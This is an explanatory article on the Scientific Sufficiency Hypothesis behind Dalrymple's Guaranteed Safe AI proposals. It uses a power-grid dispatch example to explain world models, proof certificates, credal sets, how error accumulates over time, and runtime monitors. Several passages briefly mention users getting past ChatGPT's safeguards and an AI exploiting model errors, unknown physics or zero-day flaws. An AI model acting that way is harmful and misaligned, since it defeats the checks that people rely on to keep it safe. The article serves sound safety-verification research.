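# The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis: can a formal model of the world be good enough for safety verification?

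## What does the hypothesis claim, and which safety plan depends on it?

The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is a conjecture in AI safety research that people, with help from AI, can write a mathematical description of the world good enough that any AI system proven to behave acceptably in the description will also behave acceptably in the real world. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes online as davidad, proposed it in December 2022 as one of four assumptions behind a plan for using very capable AI safely. The plan has since changed a good deal and he no longer uses its name, but the proposals that grew out of it still need some version of the hypothesis.

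### Why a proof needs a model of the world

Developers mostly check AI systems by putting a finite set of questions to them and counting the bad answers, or by asking skilled people to provoke them into misbehaving (red-teaming). Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, objects that both methods only sample a system's behaviour, so they can prove that there is a problem but give little confidence about the prompts nobody tried. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They add that a million miles of self-driving without a test driver stepping in suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but only while conditions on the road stay the same,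 and human drivers may start to bully such cars once they get used to them.

A proof covers every case, including the ones nobody thought of, but it has to be about something precisely defined. Mathematicians can prove facts about a program's inputs and outputs without knowing anything about its surroundings, for instance that a tiny change to an image never changes the label. But whether an output harms anyone depends on what happens next in the world, so a proof about harm needs a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world.

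Take an AI that dispatches a regional electricity grid: every five minutes it decides how much each power station generates. Power dispatch is one of the applications on Dalrymple's list; the numbers that follow are invented. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the world may respond to the AI's outputs. A very small one could consist of three assumptions:

- Demand rises by at most 200 megawatts in any five minutes.
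- No power station supplies more than 500 megawatts.
- The chance that two or more stations fail in the same five minutes is at most one in ten million.

The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Here it requires the probability of a power shortfall during a day to stay below one in ten thousand. The *verifier* is the procedure that checks whether the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

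Suppose the verifier establishes that the AI begins each interval with supply matching demand and 700 megawatts of battery power in reserve, unless a shortfall has already happened. The batteries can then cover a 200-megawatt surge plus the loss of the largest station, which together come to 700 megawatts, so a first shortfall needs at least two failures in one interval. A day has 288 intervals, so the probability of a double failure in any of them is at most 288 × 10⁻⁷, or about 3 in 100,000, which is within the limit. Written out in full for a machine, this argument is a *certificate*, meaning a proof, or an object standing for one, that a small trusted program can check. Although finding a certificate may take an enormous AI that nobody trusts, Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a proof checker at a few hundred lines of code.

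If a cold spell freezes several gas plants on the same night, the third assumption is false, and the power goes out even though the proof is still valid. The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis concerns these three assumptions and much larger ones of the same kind, not the arithmetic.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give the scheme in symbols. Write S for the possible states of the world, A for the AI's possible actions and O for what it can observe. A world model is then a function

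m : S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S))

where Δ stands for "probability distributions over" and 𝒫 for "sets of". Given a state and an action, the function returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. It returns a set because an assumption like "at most one in ten million" does not pin down a single number. A specification φ gives each pair of a policy π (the rule by which the AI picks its actions) and a model m a value between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates φ(π, m), and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range.

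The specification can be subtler than a blackout limit. An example in Dalrymple's thesis requires a probability below 10⁻⁴ that the AI harms someone who would have stayed unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Checking this requires using the model twice, once with the AI in charge and once with a controller that does nothing.

### The plan of December 2022

The hypothesis first appeared in a blog post by David "davidad" Dalrymple, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). The Open Agency Architecture separates jobs that a single neural network might otherwise do together: describing the world and what people want from it, planning, and acting in real time. AI services draft pieces of the world model, and people review the drafts much as programmers review code. Other services help the people with a stake in the outcome express their wishes in the model's formal language.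 A planner searches for policies that do well in the model, a simulator with formal guarantees looks for ways each policy could go wrong, and a bargaining procedure picks a policy the parties can accept. That policy is deployed only if it passes a review, and it then assigns narrow, time-limited tasks to smaller systems. The plan is meant to "end the acute risk period", the years in which a badly controlled AI could cause a global catastrophe, without causing a worse catastrophe. Dalrymple's precedent for the separation was MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learns a model of a game and uses it to plan.

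In the wording of davidad's post, the hypothesis is that it is feasible to train "a purely descriptive/predictive infra-Bayesian world-model". The model has to specify "enough critical dynamics accurately enough to end the acute risk period". It must also be "fully understood by a collection of humans", in the sense in which people understand existing science. ("Infra-Bayesian" means here, roughly, that the model keeps a whole set of probability distributions in play instead of settling on one.)

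The word "enough" ties accuracy to a purpose, so the model's builders can leave out anything that doesn't affect whether the plan works and people stay safe. The grid model, for example, contains nothing about why customers switch on their kettles. This makes the hypothesis much weaker than the claim that science can describe everything. It is also awkward to test, because the critical dynamics depend on the plan the AI comes up with.

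A "purely descriptive" model leaves out what people want. Two towns that disagree about how many blackouts are tolerable can share one model of the grid and write different specifications. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a different safety design, from the research organisation LawZero, that relies on much the same separation. The system's understanding of the world can be arbitrarily deep, but it has no preference about how the world unfolds.

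The requirement that humans understand the model seems the hardest to meet. Dalrymple concedes in his post that nothing in MuZero's training makes its model readable, and he calls the hypothesis "more speculative" for that reason. He still found it much more plausible than the alternative, which is to extract knowledge from a network trained end to end. He could not drop the requirement, because a certificate replaces trust in the AI with trust in the assumptions, and someone has to vouch for those.

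The condition also weakens an argument for the hypothesis. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that an AI can be dangerous in the most worrying ways only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that a world in which such plans work can be modelled accurately. Even if they are right, this shows only that an accurate model could exist, possibly spread over billions of network weights, and leaves open whether people could ever read it. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety method relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but not to expect that the written ones will be enough.

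### Three companion assumptions

The plan also depends on three other claims. The *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* is that people can find a set of understandable warning features that an AI can feasibly keep near zero, and that a future with all of them near zero is very probably safe from existential catastrophe. The *model-checking feasibility hypothesis* is that AI-assisted algorithms could prove high-confidence bounds on a policy's performance in the model, early enough for developers to want to switch to this method. The *time-bounded optimisation thesis* is that developers can train agents to perform well up to a time limit without locking anything in beyond it.

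Each of these can fail even if the world model is perfect. *Safety First*, an essay made up largely of Dalrymple's remarks, illustrates deontic sufficiency with his example that someone who understands nothing about music can still protect your ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. A perfect model of the grid would not provide a comparable limit for deciding, say, when it is acceptable to cut off one district to save another.

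Model checking could fail simply because it takes too much computation. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, reported that verification methods had progressed from handling networks of a hundred neurons in 2017 to a million in 2022. For agents trained by reward, though, the methods still worked only in simple environments. Even with an exact model of the grid, a dispatcher might get its best score by tying the region to one supplier for forty years. Time limits are supposed to prevent this kind of lock-in.

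davidad's post makes a further claim: if any of the four assumptions failed, the failure would show before deployment, and the attempt would be a flop and no catastrophe. For model checking this is easy to believe. No proof arrives, so nothing goes live. For scientific sufficiency it is much less obvious. The false assumption about simultaneous failures did not stop the grid proof from going through; it made the proof easier. The plan does contain a precaution, in the form of AI services that look for histories which the model permits and which people would find very surprising. That could expose a model that permits too much. A model that leaves out the cold spell permits too little, and there is no strange history for anyone to look at.

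### From a simulation to a stock of assumptions

What sort of thing is the model, though? Kolly and Segerie called it a "detailed world simulation" and compared it to a cross between Google Earth and two video games. In their version, the simulation must be precise enough that checking an AI's behaviour inside it ensures proper behaviour in reality, and cheap enough to run that developers can train an AI on it. (Dalrymple thought the whole project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.)

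The same explanation also has another version, in which the builders need a set of models large enough that reality is not too far from it. That is a different demand. A simulation has to get the course of events right, whereas a set only has to contain something close to it. The idea of a set was there from the beginning: davidad's post describes its formal model as really a large class of models. In a comment under the post the AI safety researcher Nate Soares summarised the aim as a proof that holds across "a convex set of models that hopefully contains something pretty close to reality". (In a convex set, any mixture of two members is also a member.)

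By 2024 the single grand simulation had gone. For Dalrymple and colleagues a world model need not be complete, and the right amount of detail depends on the specification and the use. They do ask it to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where feasible to err on the side of allowing more than can really happen. They also rank world models by the safety each kind would give if it worked:

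| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have audited in full |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law |
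| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world |

The condition about human understanding puts the 2022 hypothesis at about level 3 or above. One system can mix levels, using stricter models for its sensors than for the people around it.

Dalrymple gave his most recent formulation in *Alignment with Awakening*, a mid-2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He described a model as a basis for settling questions such as whether one can prove that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 percent, and said people commonly misunderstand it as giving a simulated run of the future. The proof may be too complicated for any human to follow, and it may contain neural networks as long as it also bounds their error. For example, a network can propose a solution to a differential equation, and substituting the solution back into the equation shows how far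 off it is. Only the underlying assumptions have to be readable, and he expects those to be "barely comprehensible" to the scientific community as a whole.

In the grid example, a simulator plays a day forward from its weather and demand. Ten thousand runs without a blackout are only ten thousand samples, so simulation has the same problem as testing. The three assumptions cannot produce a run of any day, because they do not specify the demand at noon, but they still yield the bound of 3 in 100,000. So our inability to forecast the weather fifteen years ahead does not by itself refute the 2026 form of the hypothesis. The hypothesis also no longer claims that the whole model takes little compute to run, although developers still have to train the controller on something.

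A bound can also be too loose to be useful. Suppose the lowest upper bound engineers can justify for the probability of a double failure is one in a hundred thousand per interval. The same arithmetic then gives a bound of 0.3 percent a day, nearly thirty times the limit, so the grid can't be certified even if it is in fact safe.

### One model for everything, or one for each job

How much of the world a model must cover to be good enough varies widely. In davidad's post, the AI builds planetary-scale infrastructure, and the coalition in charge might set its time limit at some number of decades. Such a plan affects power, food, disease, markets and governments together, so one model has to cover all of them and their effects on each other. Dalrymple's thesis has a modest example of such an effect, in which a lockdown changes the pattern of demand on the power grid. The strong version of the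 hypothesis is that a model this broad can be good enough for safety verification.

The weak version says that for each bounded use, people can build a model adequate to that use. Dalrymple chose applications with this in mind. The science should be "known in principle", with a solid consensus and good enough measurements. The outcome should be "predictable in principle", which excludes systems where tiny differences at the start come to dominate the outcome. Ammann keeps energy dispatch among the examples in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the thesis she wrote after taking over the programme. She observes that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

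Dalrymple still thinks the larger model is technically possible. He told The Cognitive Revolution that humanity more or less has the right scientific theories at the scale of its own infrastructure, and that thousands or hundreds of thousands of scientists, with AI assistance, could audit a formal version of them. But he has given up the political premise that every developer with enough computing power would agree to work this way.

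If engineers succeed in modelling a grid, that supports the weak version but barely affects the case for the strong one. If nobody can model how a government will react to a shock, that is strong evidence against the strong version, but the dispatcher can still be verified, at least until governments start reacting to its decisions. The weak version is easier to believe, but it would also achieve less. In the same interview Dalrymple estimated that 5 to 12 percent of GDP comes from tasks for which people could write a specification with a single correct answer, the kind he would hand to a superintelligence in a box. Good models for separate jobs would also do nothing about an AI whose owners never put it behind a verifier, and the 2022 plan was meant to deal with such AIs.

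## When does a proof about a model hold for the world?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of verification as a route to AI safety, objects that any safety proof will only concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers proved that its onboard software would run as designed, but they proved nothing about the landing, or about what a short circuit would do to the computer. Nora Ammann answers him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is a perfect copy of the world, but argues that the model has to be sound, which is a weaker requirement than being exact.

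### Sound and exact

A model is *sound* if everything it rules out is impossible. It is *exact* if, in addition, everything it allows is possible. Ammann's example is a model that specifies only that a system's temperature is below 50 degrees. If the temperature stays around 30, the model is vague but not wrong. In the grid example, the assumption that no power station supplies more than 500 megawatts is sound if the largest one supplies 430, and the blackout proof still holds because it depends only on the limit. Similarly, a probability bound of "at most one in ten million" is sound if the real chance is one in a billion.

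A model can leave out nearly everything and still consist entirely of true statements, so pointing out that every model simplifies is not enough of a criticism. Dickson's objection still leaves open who can vouch for the limits.

Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness precisely for a model that changes over time. Suppose the real grid's state includes details as fine as the temperature of each cable, while the model's state includes only the number of stations running. Starting from a detailed state, we can get the next count either by letting the real grid run for a step and then counting, or by counting first and then running the model for a step. The model is a *sound abstraction* if every count the first method can produce is also one the second can produce. If this holds for every step, it holds for any number of steps, because each step starts from a state the model already allows.

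Ammann also cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. By her account, this was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. This is decent evidence that a model can leave out microscopic detail and still be useful, but not that the model is sound, because, as she notes, nobody has a certified bound on the springs' error.

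### A bound from a set of probabilities

The mathematics of sound but inexact probabilities is older than the AI safety proposals. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that people should sometimes decline to name a probability because, on some evidence, "making a numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). Economists call this kind of uncertainty *Knightian*. One can represent it with a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions, none of which is ruled out. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) credits Levi with the term "credal set", Peter Walley with the general theory, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler with showing that natural axioms about preferences lead to judging each choice by its worst case over such a set.

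Formally, a credal set is convex and also closed, which means that it includes its boundary. *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* (De Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur, 2008) gives as an example the set of distributions in which no outcome has a probability above one half, and as a counterexample the set in which at least one outcome has a probability of one half or more. The second set is not convex because it contains the distributions that make rain, snow or sunshine certain, but not their equal mixture, which gives each outcome a probability of only one third. Requiring convexity does not raise the worst-case probability of harm, because a mixture of two distributions never makes harm more probable than the worse of the two does.

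Now let C be the credal set, p the true distribution and H the event that harm occurs. Then

if p ∈ C, p(H) ≤ max { q(H) : q ∈ C }.

Because p is in the set, its value cannot exceed the maximum over the set, even if we don't know which member p is. This inequality is the only link between the model and the world, and the proof depends entirely on the assumption that the set contains p.

### How error adds up over time

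Many models, including typical simulators, assign a single exact probability to each event rather than a set of possibilities, and are slightly wrong everywhere. Suppose the verifier proves that harm has probability at most d in such a model, and that each step of the model is off by at most ε in *total variation*, meaning that the model's probability for any event differs from the real one by at most ε. What bound does the proof then give on the real probability of harm after T steps?

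Imagine running the model and the real process side by side from the same starting point. A standard construction links their random draws so that, at any step where they still agree, they part ways with probability at most ε. Over T steps, then, they part ways at some point with probability at most Tε. If they never do, harm occurs in one exactly when it occurs in the other. Hence

real probability of harm ≤ d + Tε.

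Suppose a verifier has proved that, in a model of the grid, the chance of a blackout during a 30-day month is at most one in a million. Suppose also that the model's hourly error is at most 0.0001, which would be excellent for a model of anything involving weather. A month has 720 hours, so the bound for the real grid is 0.000001 + 720 × 0.0001, or about 7 percent, almost all of it from model error. Dalrymple and colleagues make a very similar calculation in a footnote: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proven policy meets its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 93 percent here.

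Better mathematics cannot lower the 7 percent figure without more information, because all of the model's error could fall on the one event that matters. If the model puts the hourly chance of a blackout at practically zero and the real chance is 0.0001, the model satisfies the error limit, yet the grid has about a 7 percent chance of a blackout within the month.

A much less detailed model leaves nearly everything about the grid open and only requires the hourly chance of failure to be between 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶, whatever happened in earlier hours. In the worst case this model allows, the chance of failure is 10⁻⁶ every hour, or about 0.07 percent over the month. This is a hundred times lower than the bound from the detailed simulator, because the modeller focused on the one number that the specification depends on.

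The comparison makes the vague model look slightly better than it is, because its upper limit is a strong claim. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million hours, from a clean record alone, would take about three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years of running one grid. Engineers usually get such numbers by multiplying probabilities instead, a method Dalrymple and colleagues mention. If two redundant parts each fail at most once in a thousand tries, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million tries. But the failures in the cold spell were not independent.

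Since the bound worsens with every step, one response is to shorten the *time horizon*, the period the guarantee covers. Ammann describes licensing the AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier clears it again. In a variant called the black-box simplex architecture, an advanced controller only has to keep the system in states from which a simpler, more cautious controller could recover, and the verifier may need to look only about two steps ahead.

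These arrangements help because new measurements replace old estimates of the system's state, and because people can correct the model. If nobody corrects it, twelve monthly certificates that each allow a 0.07 percent risk still allow a risk of nearly 0.9 percent over the year. In the simplex design, safety depends on the cautious controller, and proving that this controller can always recover also requires a model.

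### Working out the worst case

The worst member of the set was obvious when there was only one hourly chance. In general, the worst choice in one state depends on what may happen next, and de Cooman and colleagues show how to find it by working backwards.

A simple model of a power grid has three states: normal, strained and blacked out. The probabilities here are invented, and are much too large so that they are easier to read. A normal grid becomes strained in the next hour with a probability between 10 and 20 percent, and otherwise stays normal. A strained grid blacks out in the next hour with a probability between 1 and 5 percent, returns to normal with a probability between 50 and 90 percent, and otherwise stays strained. A blacked-out grid stays blacked out. What is the highest probability of a blackout within three hours under these assumptions?

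The calculation works backward from the end. With no hours left, a grid that is still running is safe. With one hour left, a normal grid is also safe because it can't black out directly, while a strained grid has a worst-case blackout probability of 5 percent.

With two hours left, the worst case for a normal grid is that it becomes strained with the highest allowed probability, which gives a blackout probability of 0.20 × 0.05, or 1 percent. The worst case for a strained grid puts as much probability as the ranges permit on the worst next state, blackout (5 percent), and as little as possible on the best, normal (50 percent). The remaining 45 percent goes on strained, so the total is 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.05 = 7.25 percent. The calculation for three hours then uses these two-hour results.

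| Hours left | Worst case from normal | Worst case from strained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 7.25% |
| 3 | 2.25% | 8.76% |

So a grid that starts out normal has at most a 2.25 percent chance of a blackout within three hours. Taking the most favourable values throughout gives about 0.2 percent, and the true probability lies between the two.

De Cooman and colleagues prove that the backward method gives the same answer as trying every combination of allowed probabilities in every possible history. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of hours, but the work for the backward method grows only in proportion to the hours. Their theorem also matters for safety because it lets the probabilities change from hour to hour, and even depend on the whole past, as long as each stays within its range. The real grid therefore doesn't have to be a three-state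 process with fixed odds.

An AI that chooses actions adds one more operation. In each state s, every action a has its own credal set C(s, a), and the planner picks the action whose worst case is mildest:

vₖ₊₁(s) = minₐ max { Σ q(s′) vₖ(s′) : q ∈ C(s, a) }

where vₖ(s) is the worst-case probability of harm with k steps left and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is *robust dynamic programming*. *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave and credits the fuller theory to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, both in 2005. They proved that, for a fixed policy with no end date, repeating the worst-case step converges on a unique answer. Engineers can use it today: according to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026), the model checkers PRISM and Storm both implement it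 for decision problems with interval probabilities.

The method requires *rectangularity*, meaning that the worst case in one state can occur together with the worst case in any other. Real uncertainties are often linked. Suppose that in hot weather the grid has a 20 percent chance of becoming strained, and a strained grid has a 1 percent chance of blacking out. In cold weather the chances are 10 and 5 percent. The chance of a blackout within two hours is then 0.2 percent in hot weather and 0.5 percent in cold weather. The table gives 1 percent because the calculation combines the 20 percent from hot weather with the 5 percent from cold weather.

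*Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) has a similar example, in which the wind might push a drone into an obstacle on its left or on its right but is unlikely to do both. Treating each transition separately is still sound, but it produces very conservative policies.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) presents a proof that keeping the links can make the problem NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case of it quickly. This holds even when the policy is fixed and the only task is to decide whether its worst case falls below some threshold. The proof uses the uncertain probabilities to encode a problem known to be hard, deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits each node exactly once. A particular grid may be far easier, and a certificate needs only a valid upper bound on the worst case, but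 the bounds that are easy to compute are loose.

### What infra-Bayesianism adds

Everything so far takes the credal set as given. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel, started from a problem about learning that she explained on the podcast AXRP (2021): most reinforcement learning theory assumes that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly, and the real world is too complex for that. A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false can still become very confident in one of them.

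In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis may describe one aspect of the world and leave the rest open. An example is "Demand rises by at most 200 megawatts in any five minutes." This hypothesis can be exactly true despite describing so little, and a learner may be able to discover it.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains the mathematics accessibly. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a weight λ and a fixed bonus b. Under that member, a plan with return f has the value λ·E[f] + b, where E[f] is the average return under μ. The agent judges each plan by its lowest value across the set.

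The agent needs the bonus for learning. Suppose one member gives a 90 percent chance of a mild forecast tomorrow, and the plan would earn 0.5 on average if the forecast were cold. When the forecast is mild, a Bayesian discards the cold branch. The infra-Bayesian agent adds that branch's contribution, 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, to the bonus and then rescales the set. Without this step, the agent might choose the plan with the best worst case in the evening and abandon it in the morning, even though it had already planned for that forecast. If the set has a single member, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

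Infra-Bayesianism also covers environments that respond to the agent's policy, not just to its actions. Robust decision processes normally exclude such environments. For example, electricity traders might work out the dispatcher's rule and bid against it. A robust decision process could still account for this if its set of possible environments were wide enough to include everything the traders might do, but widening the set usually gives looser guarantees.

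Aryal and colleagues implemented what they describe as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind. Its worst-case performance was better than that of classical learners, but it handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so it can't handle even the three-state grid.

The theory of learning is more developed. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studied a learner that repeatedly chooses among options, each with an unknown credal set of outcomes. The learner's *regret* is how far its reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true sets. For a large class of these problems, regret over T rounds grows only like √T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended such bounds to a wider class that includes small reinforcement learning problems.

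Neither work supplied an efficient algorithm, and in October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak found that efficient learning may be possible only in a narrow range of cases. Their fast learner works when the options and the outcomes each form a ball and linear equations relate them. If the outcomes instead form a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, made up of all mixtures of a finite list of outcomes), the problem is NP-hard, even for someone who already knows the true hypothesis and only has to pick the best option. They also constructed a case where picking the best option is easy but learning is still hard.

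This is less of a problem for safety verification, because people give the verifier the set, which makes its job easier than a learner's. Low regret also doesn't guarantee safety. A month has about 720 hours, and √720 is about 27, so, ignoring constants, a √T bound would allow the equivalent of 27 hours of total failure in a month of learning. A more immediate obstacle is that a real dispatcher observes its grid through imperfect sensors. When the state is partly hidden, robust dynamic programming has to run over beliefs about the state, which limits it to small problems, according to *Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (2024).

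### The price of soundness

A model can always be sound if its claims are weak enough. For example, a model that only bounds the hourly chance of failure between 0 and 1 can't be wrong, but nobody can certify anything with it.

The trouble starts long before that extreme, as it did with the loose bound on double failures. If the regulator accepts a monthly blackout risk of 0.1 percent, the range from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ passes with a risk of 0.07 percent, but doubling its upper end loses the certificate. As the set widens further, every policy fails, including the cautious backup controller and switching the AI off, because the model now contains worlds in which a blackout happens whatever anyone does.

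All actions do equally badly in such worlds, so these worlds make no difference to a planner that only compares actions, but they rule out a certificate with an absolute limit. A specification that counts only the harm the AI adds, like the one in Dalrymple's thesis, avoids this problem.

More data does not always narrow a set of probabilities that starts out too wide. Susanna Rinard's *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* argues that someone who responds to total ignorance by allowing every probability from 0 to 1 can, in certain cases, never learn. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that favours a hypothesis a hundred to one multiplies its odds by a hundred, but if the starting odds could have been anything, the new odds can still be anything. So a modeller has to exclude some possibilities at the outset, on grounds other than the data, and any of those exclusions may be a mistake.

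### When the truth lies outside the set

In practice, modellers often draw the set as a region around an estimate from data. Grand-Clément asks readers to show, as an exercise, that a policy then does at least as well as its guaranteed worst case with at least the probability that the set contains the true process. A region drawn with 95 percent confidence therefore can't by itself support a one-in-a-million guarantee, however small the probabilities in the proof are. The exercise also assumes that a single fixed process generated the data and continues to operate afterwards.

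If the true process falls outside the set, the inequality for credal sets gives no bound. But if the true distribution at every step is within ε of some member of the set, the side-by-side argument applies again, and the real probability of harm is at most the worst case in the set plus Tε.

This gives a meaning to the hope, expressed in discussions of the 2022 plan, that the set will contain something close to reality. The grid's worst case of 0.072 percent is 0.028 percentage points below the limit of 0.1 percent. Spread over 720 hours, that margin allows an error of about four in ten million per hour. A model with ten times that error would be very accurate for most purposes, but here it would void the certificate. We also can't count on the errors being in harmless places if the planner is good at finding the harmful ones.

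A set of models in which stations always fail independently can include every failure rate from zero to the worst on record and still exclude a night like the cold spell, when they all freeze together. Widening the range of rates doesn't help, because the modeller left out the connection between the stations. The modeller could drop the independence assumption, but that has the drawback described above, and someone would have to think of it. Ammann's further defence is a *runtime monitor*, a program that compares observations with the model during use and switches to a more conservative controller when they disagree. The monitor works if it detects the disagreement before the damage occurs.

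### Kinds of guarantee

Dickson also accuses the advocates of promising zero failure rates. Ammann replies that he sets up a false choice between complete certainty and rough estimates, and she distinguishes three kinds of proof.

A yes-or-no proof establishes that something never happens, such as two subsystems running at the same time. It is no better protected against errors in the model than other proofs are. With d = 0 in the formula above, an hourly error of 0.0001 still adds up to 7 percent over a month.

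A sound bound is a proven upper limit on a probability, such as a 1 percent limit on the chance that a component overheats during operation. The credal-set calculations in this section all give bounds of this kind. For physical systems, a bound is usually more accurate than a claim that a harm cannot happen, because few harms are strictly impossible.

A proof of convergence is weaker, because it establishes only that an estimate would settle on a correct answer if the computation ran for long enough. At any point, the estimate may be far too low because the sampling hasn't yet found a rare cluster of bad outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues include such estimates in their definition of Guaranteed Safe AI, but they place them at levels 6 and 7 on their 0-to-10 scale of verifiers and ask for at least level 8 where the guarantee has to be strong. Level 8 provides a formula for how much remains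 unchecked after a given running time. Level 9 provides a sound bound, and level 10 provides one with a proof short enough for people to read. The scale rates only the verifier, so even a level 10 proof could be about a level 1 world model, which is a trained black-box simulator that nobody can inspect.

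## How much of the world must the model cover?

A sound model can be vague about demand or the weather, but it needs some limit on everything that could cause the harm, including rare events like the cold spell. Kolly and Segerie call this difficulty *completeness*, and they warn that a precise enough model might need a large portion of human knowledge. They would leave out the physics below quantum chemistry, but many scales remain above it, each with its own theory, and they say it is unclear how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model has to include.

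Nobody can avoid this problem by simulating everything from the bottom up. A commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry simulation reported that it takes days on hundreds of processor cores to estimate how atomic nuclei move in a cube one nanometre wide. A room of 50 cubic metres contains 5 × 10²⁸ such cubes. Knowing the laws of physics perfectly would not be enough either. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

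How much the model must cover depends on the specification as well as the task. In his comment under davidad's post, Nate Soares used the toy task of putting on a plate two strawberries that are identical down to their cells but not their molecules. The proof must show that the AI does this "and has no other high-level effect". Proving that the AI completes the task requires a model of strawberries, plates and laboratory equipment. To rule out other high-level effects, the model must also cover everything else that an AI able to copy a strawberry cell by cell could affect.

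### Four ways to shrink the model

Kolly and Segerie first suggest forbidding any plan whose effects the model can't bound. Suppose a plan might interfere with experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The model can't put a useful bound on what would happen next, so the proof fails and the plan never runs. The builders can leave advanced physics out of the model because any AI that passes the check will stay away from it. Dalrymple and colleagues would have the specification also require the system to stay within the conditions where current physical theories are accurate.

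The model still has to describe the border of the forbidden area. A grid dispatcher that supplies CERN with electricity affects the experiments whenever it cuts the power. To allow a power cut, the model needs an assumption such as "a power cut stops the accelerator and does nothing worse", and someone who knows accelerators has to vouch for it. The approach also assumes that the AI doesn't know any physics that its modellers don't. Otherwise, an action that looks ordinary in the model could have effects that the model leaves out. Nora Ammann accepts this limit in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, restricting the approach to AIs that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

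Software has the same problem on a smaller scale. Another commenter on Kolly and Segerie's explanation asked whether the model would have to include every *zero-day*, a security flaw that the software's makers don't know about. The reply was that it wouldn't, because during training the developers would reject and penalise any action that the model can't confidently distinguish from an attack on an unknown flaw. The guarantee would then be that a given action is very unlikely to exploit a flaw, not that the software has none. This is easier to prove, although the commenter still doubted that anyone could do it soon for an AI that does useful work.

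Builders can also save effort by using fine detail only where it matters. A model for a robot working in a room generally doesn't need the microscopic level, but if the robot is running a chemistry experiment, the model has to include enough chemistry to rule out an explosion. It is hard to know when the model needs more detail, because ordinary tasks can also involve dangerous chemistry. For example, a cleaning robot that mixes bleach with an ammonia-based cleaner produces toxic gas. A modeller could treat every mixture outside an approved list as dangerous, which needs far less chemistry than predicting the reaction, but the list still has to be correct.

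A third way to limit what the model must cover is to shorten its time horizon. In Kolly and Segerie's version of the plan, the top-level AI might work for a week at a time and the narrow agents under it for a minute. The narrow agents train in higher-resolution simulators of a small part of the world. Over one minute, a power-grid model can treat the number of power stations as fixed and ignore next year's election.

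A reply under the explanation, offered as a guess at Dalrymple's view, goes further and suggests that the agent will have no effect on the world once its time is up. The agent does stop acting then, but its earlier actions can still have consequences. For example, a virus that escapes in the agent's last minute keeps spreading. So either the model has to continue past the deadline, or the proof has to show that the agent leaves the world in a state people can recover from.

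The last approach, limiting what the system can make, seems the most promising of the four. Dalrymple gave an example in his 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. Verifying that a genetic sequence is not a virus would require a great deal of biology. He would instead have a superintelligent AI manage a factory that makes protective equipment such as masks, and verify only that the robots make masks and not something else, such as drones. That proof would need to cover machines, materials and control software, but not how a virus enters a cell. The masks may also help against pathogens that nobody has predicted.

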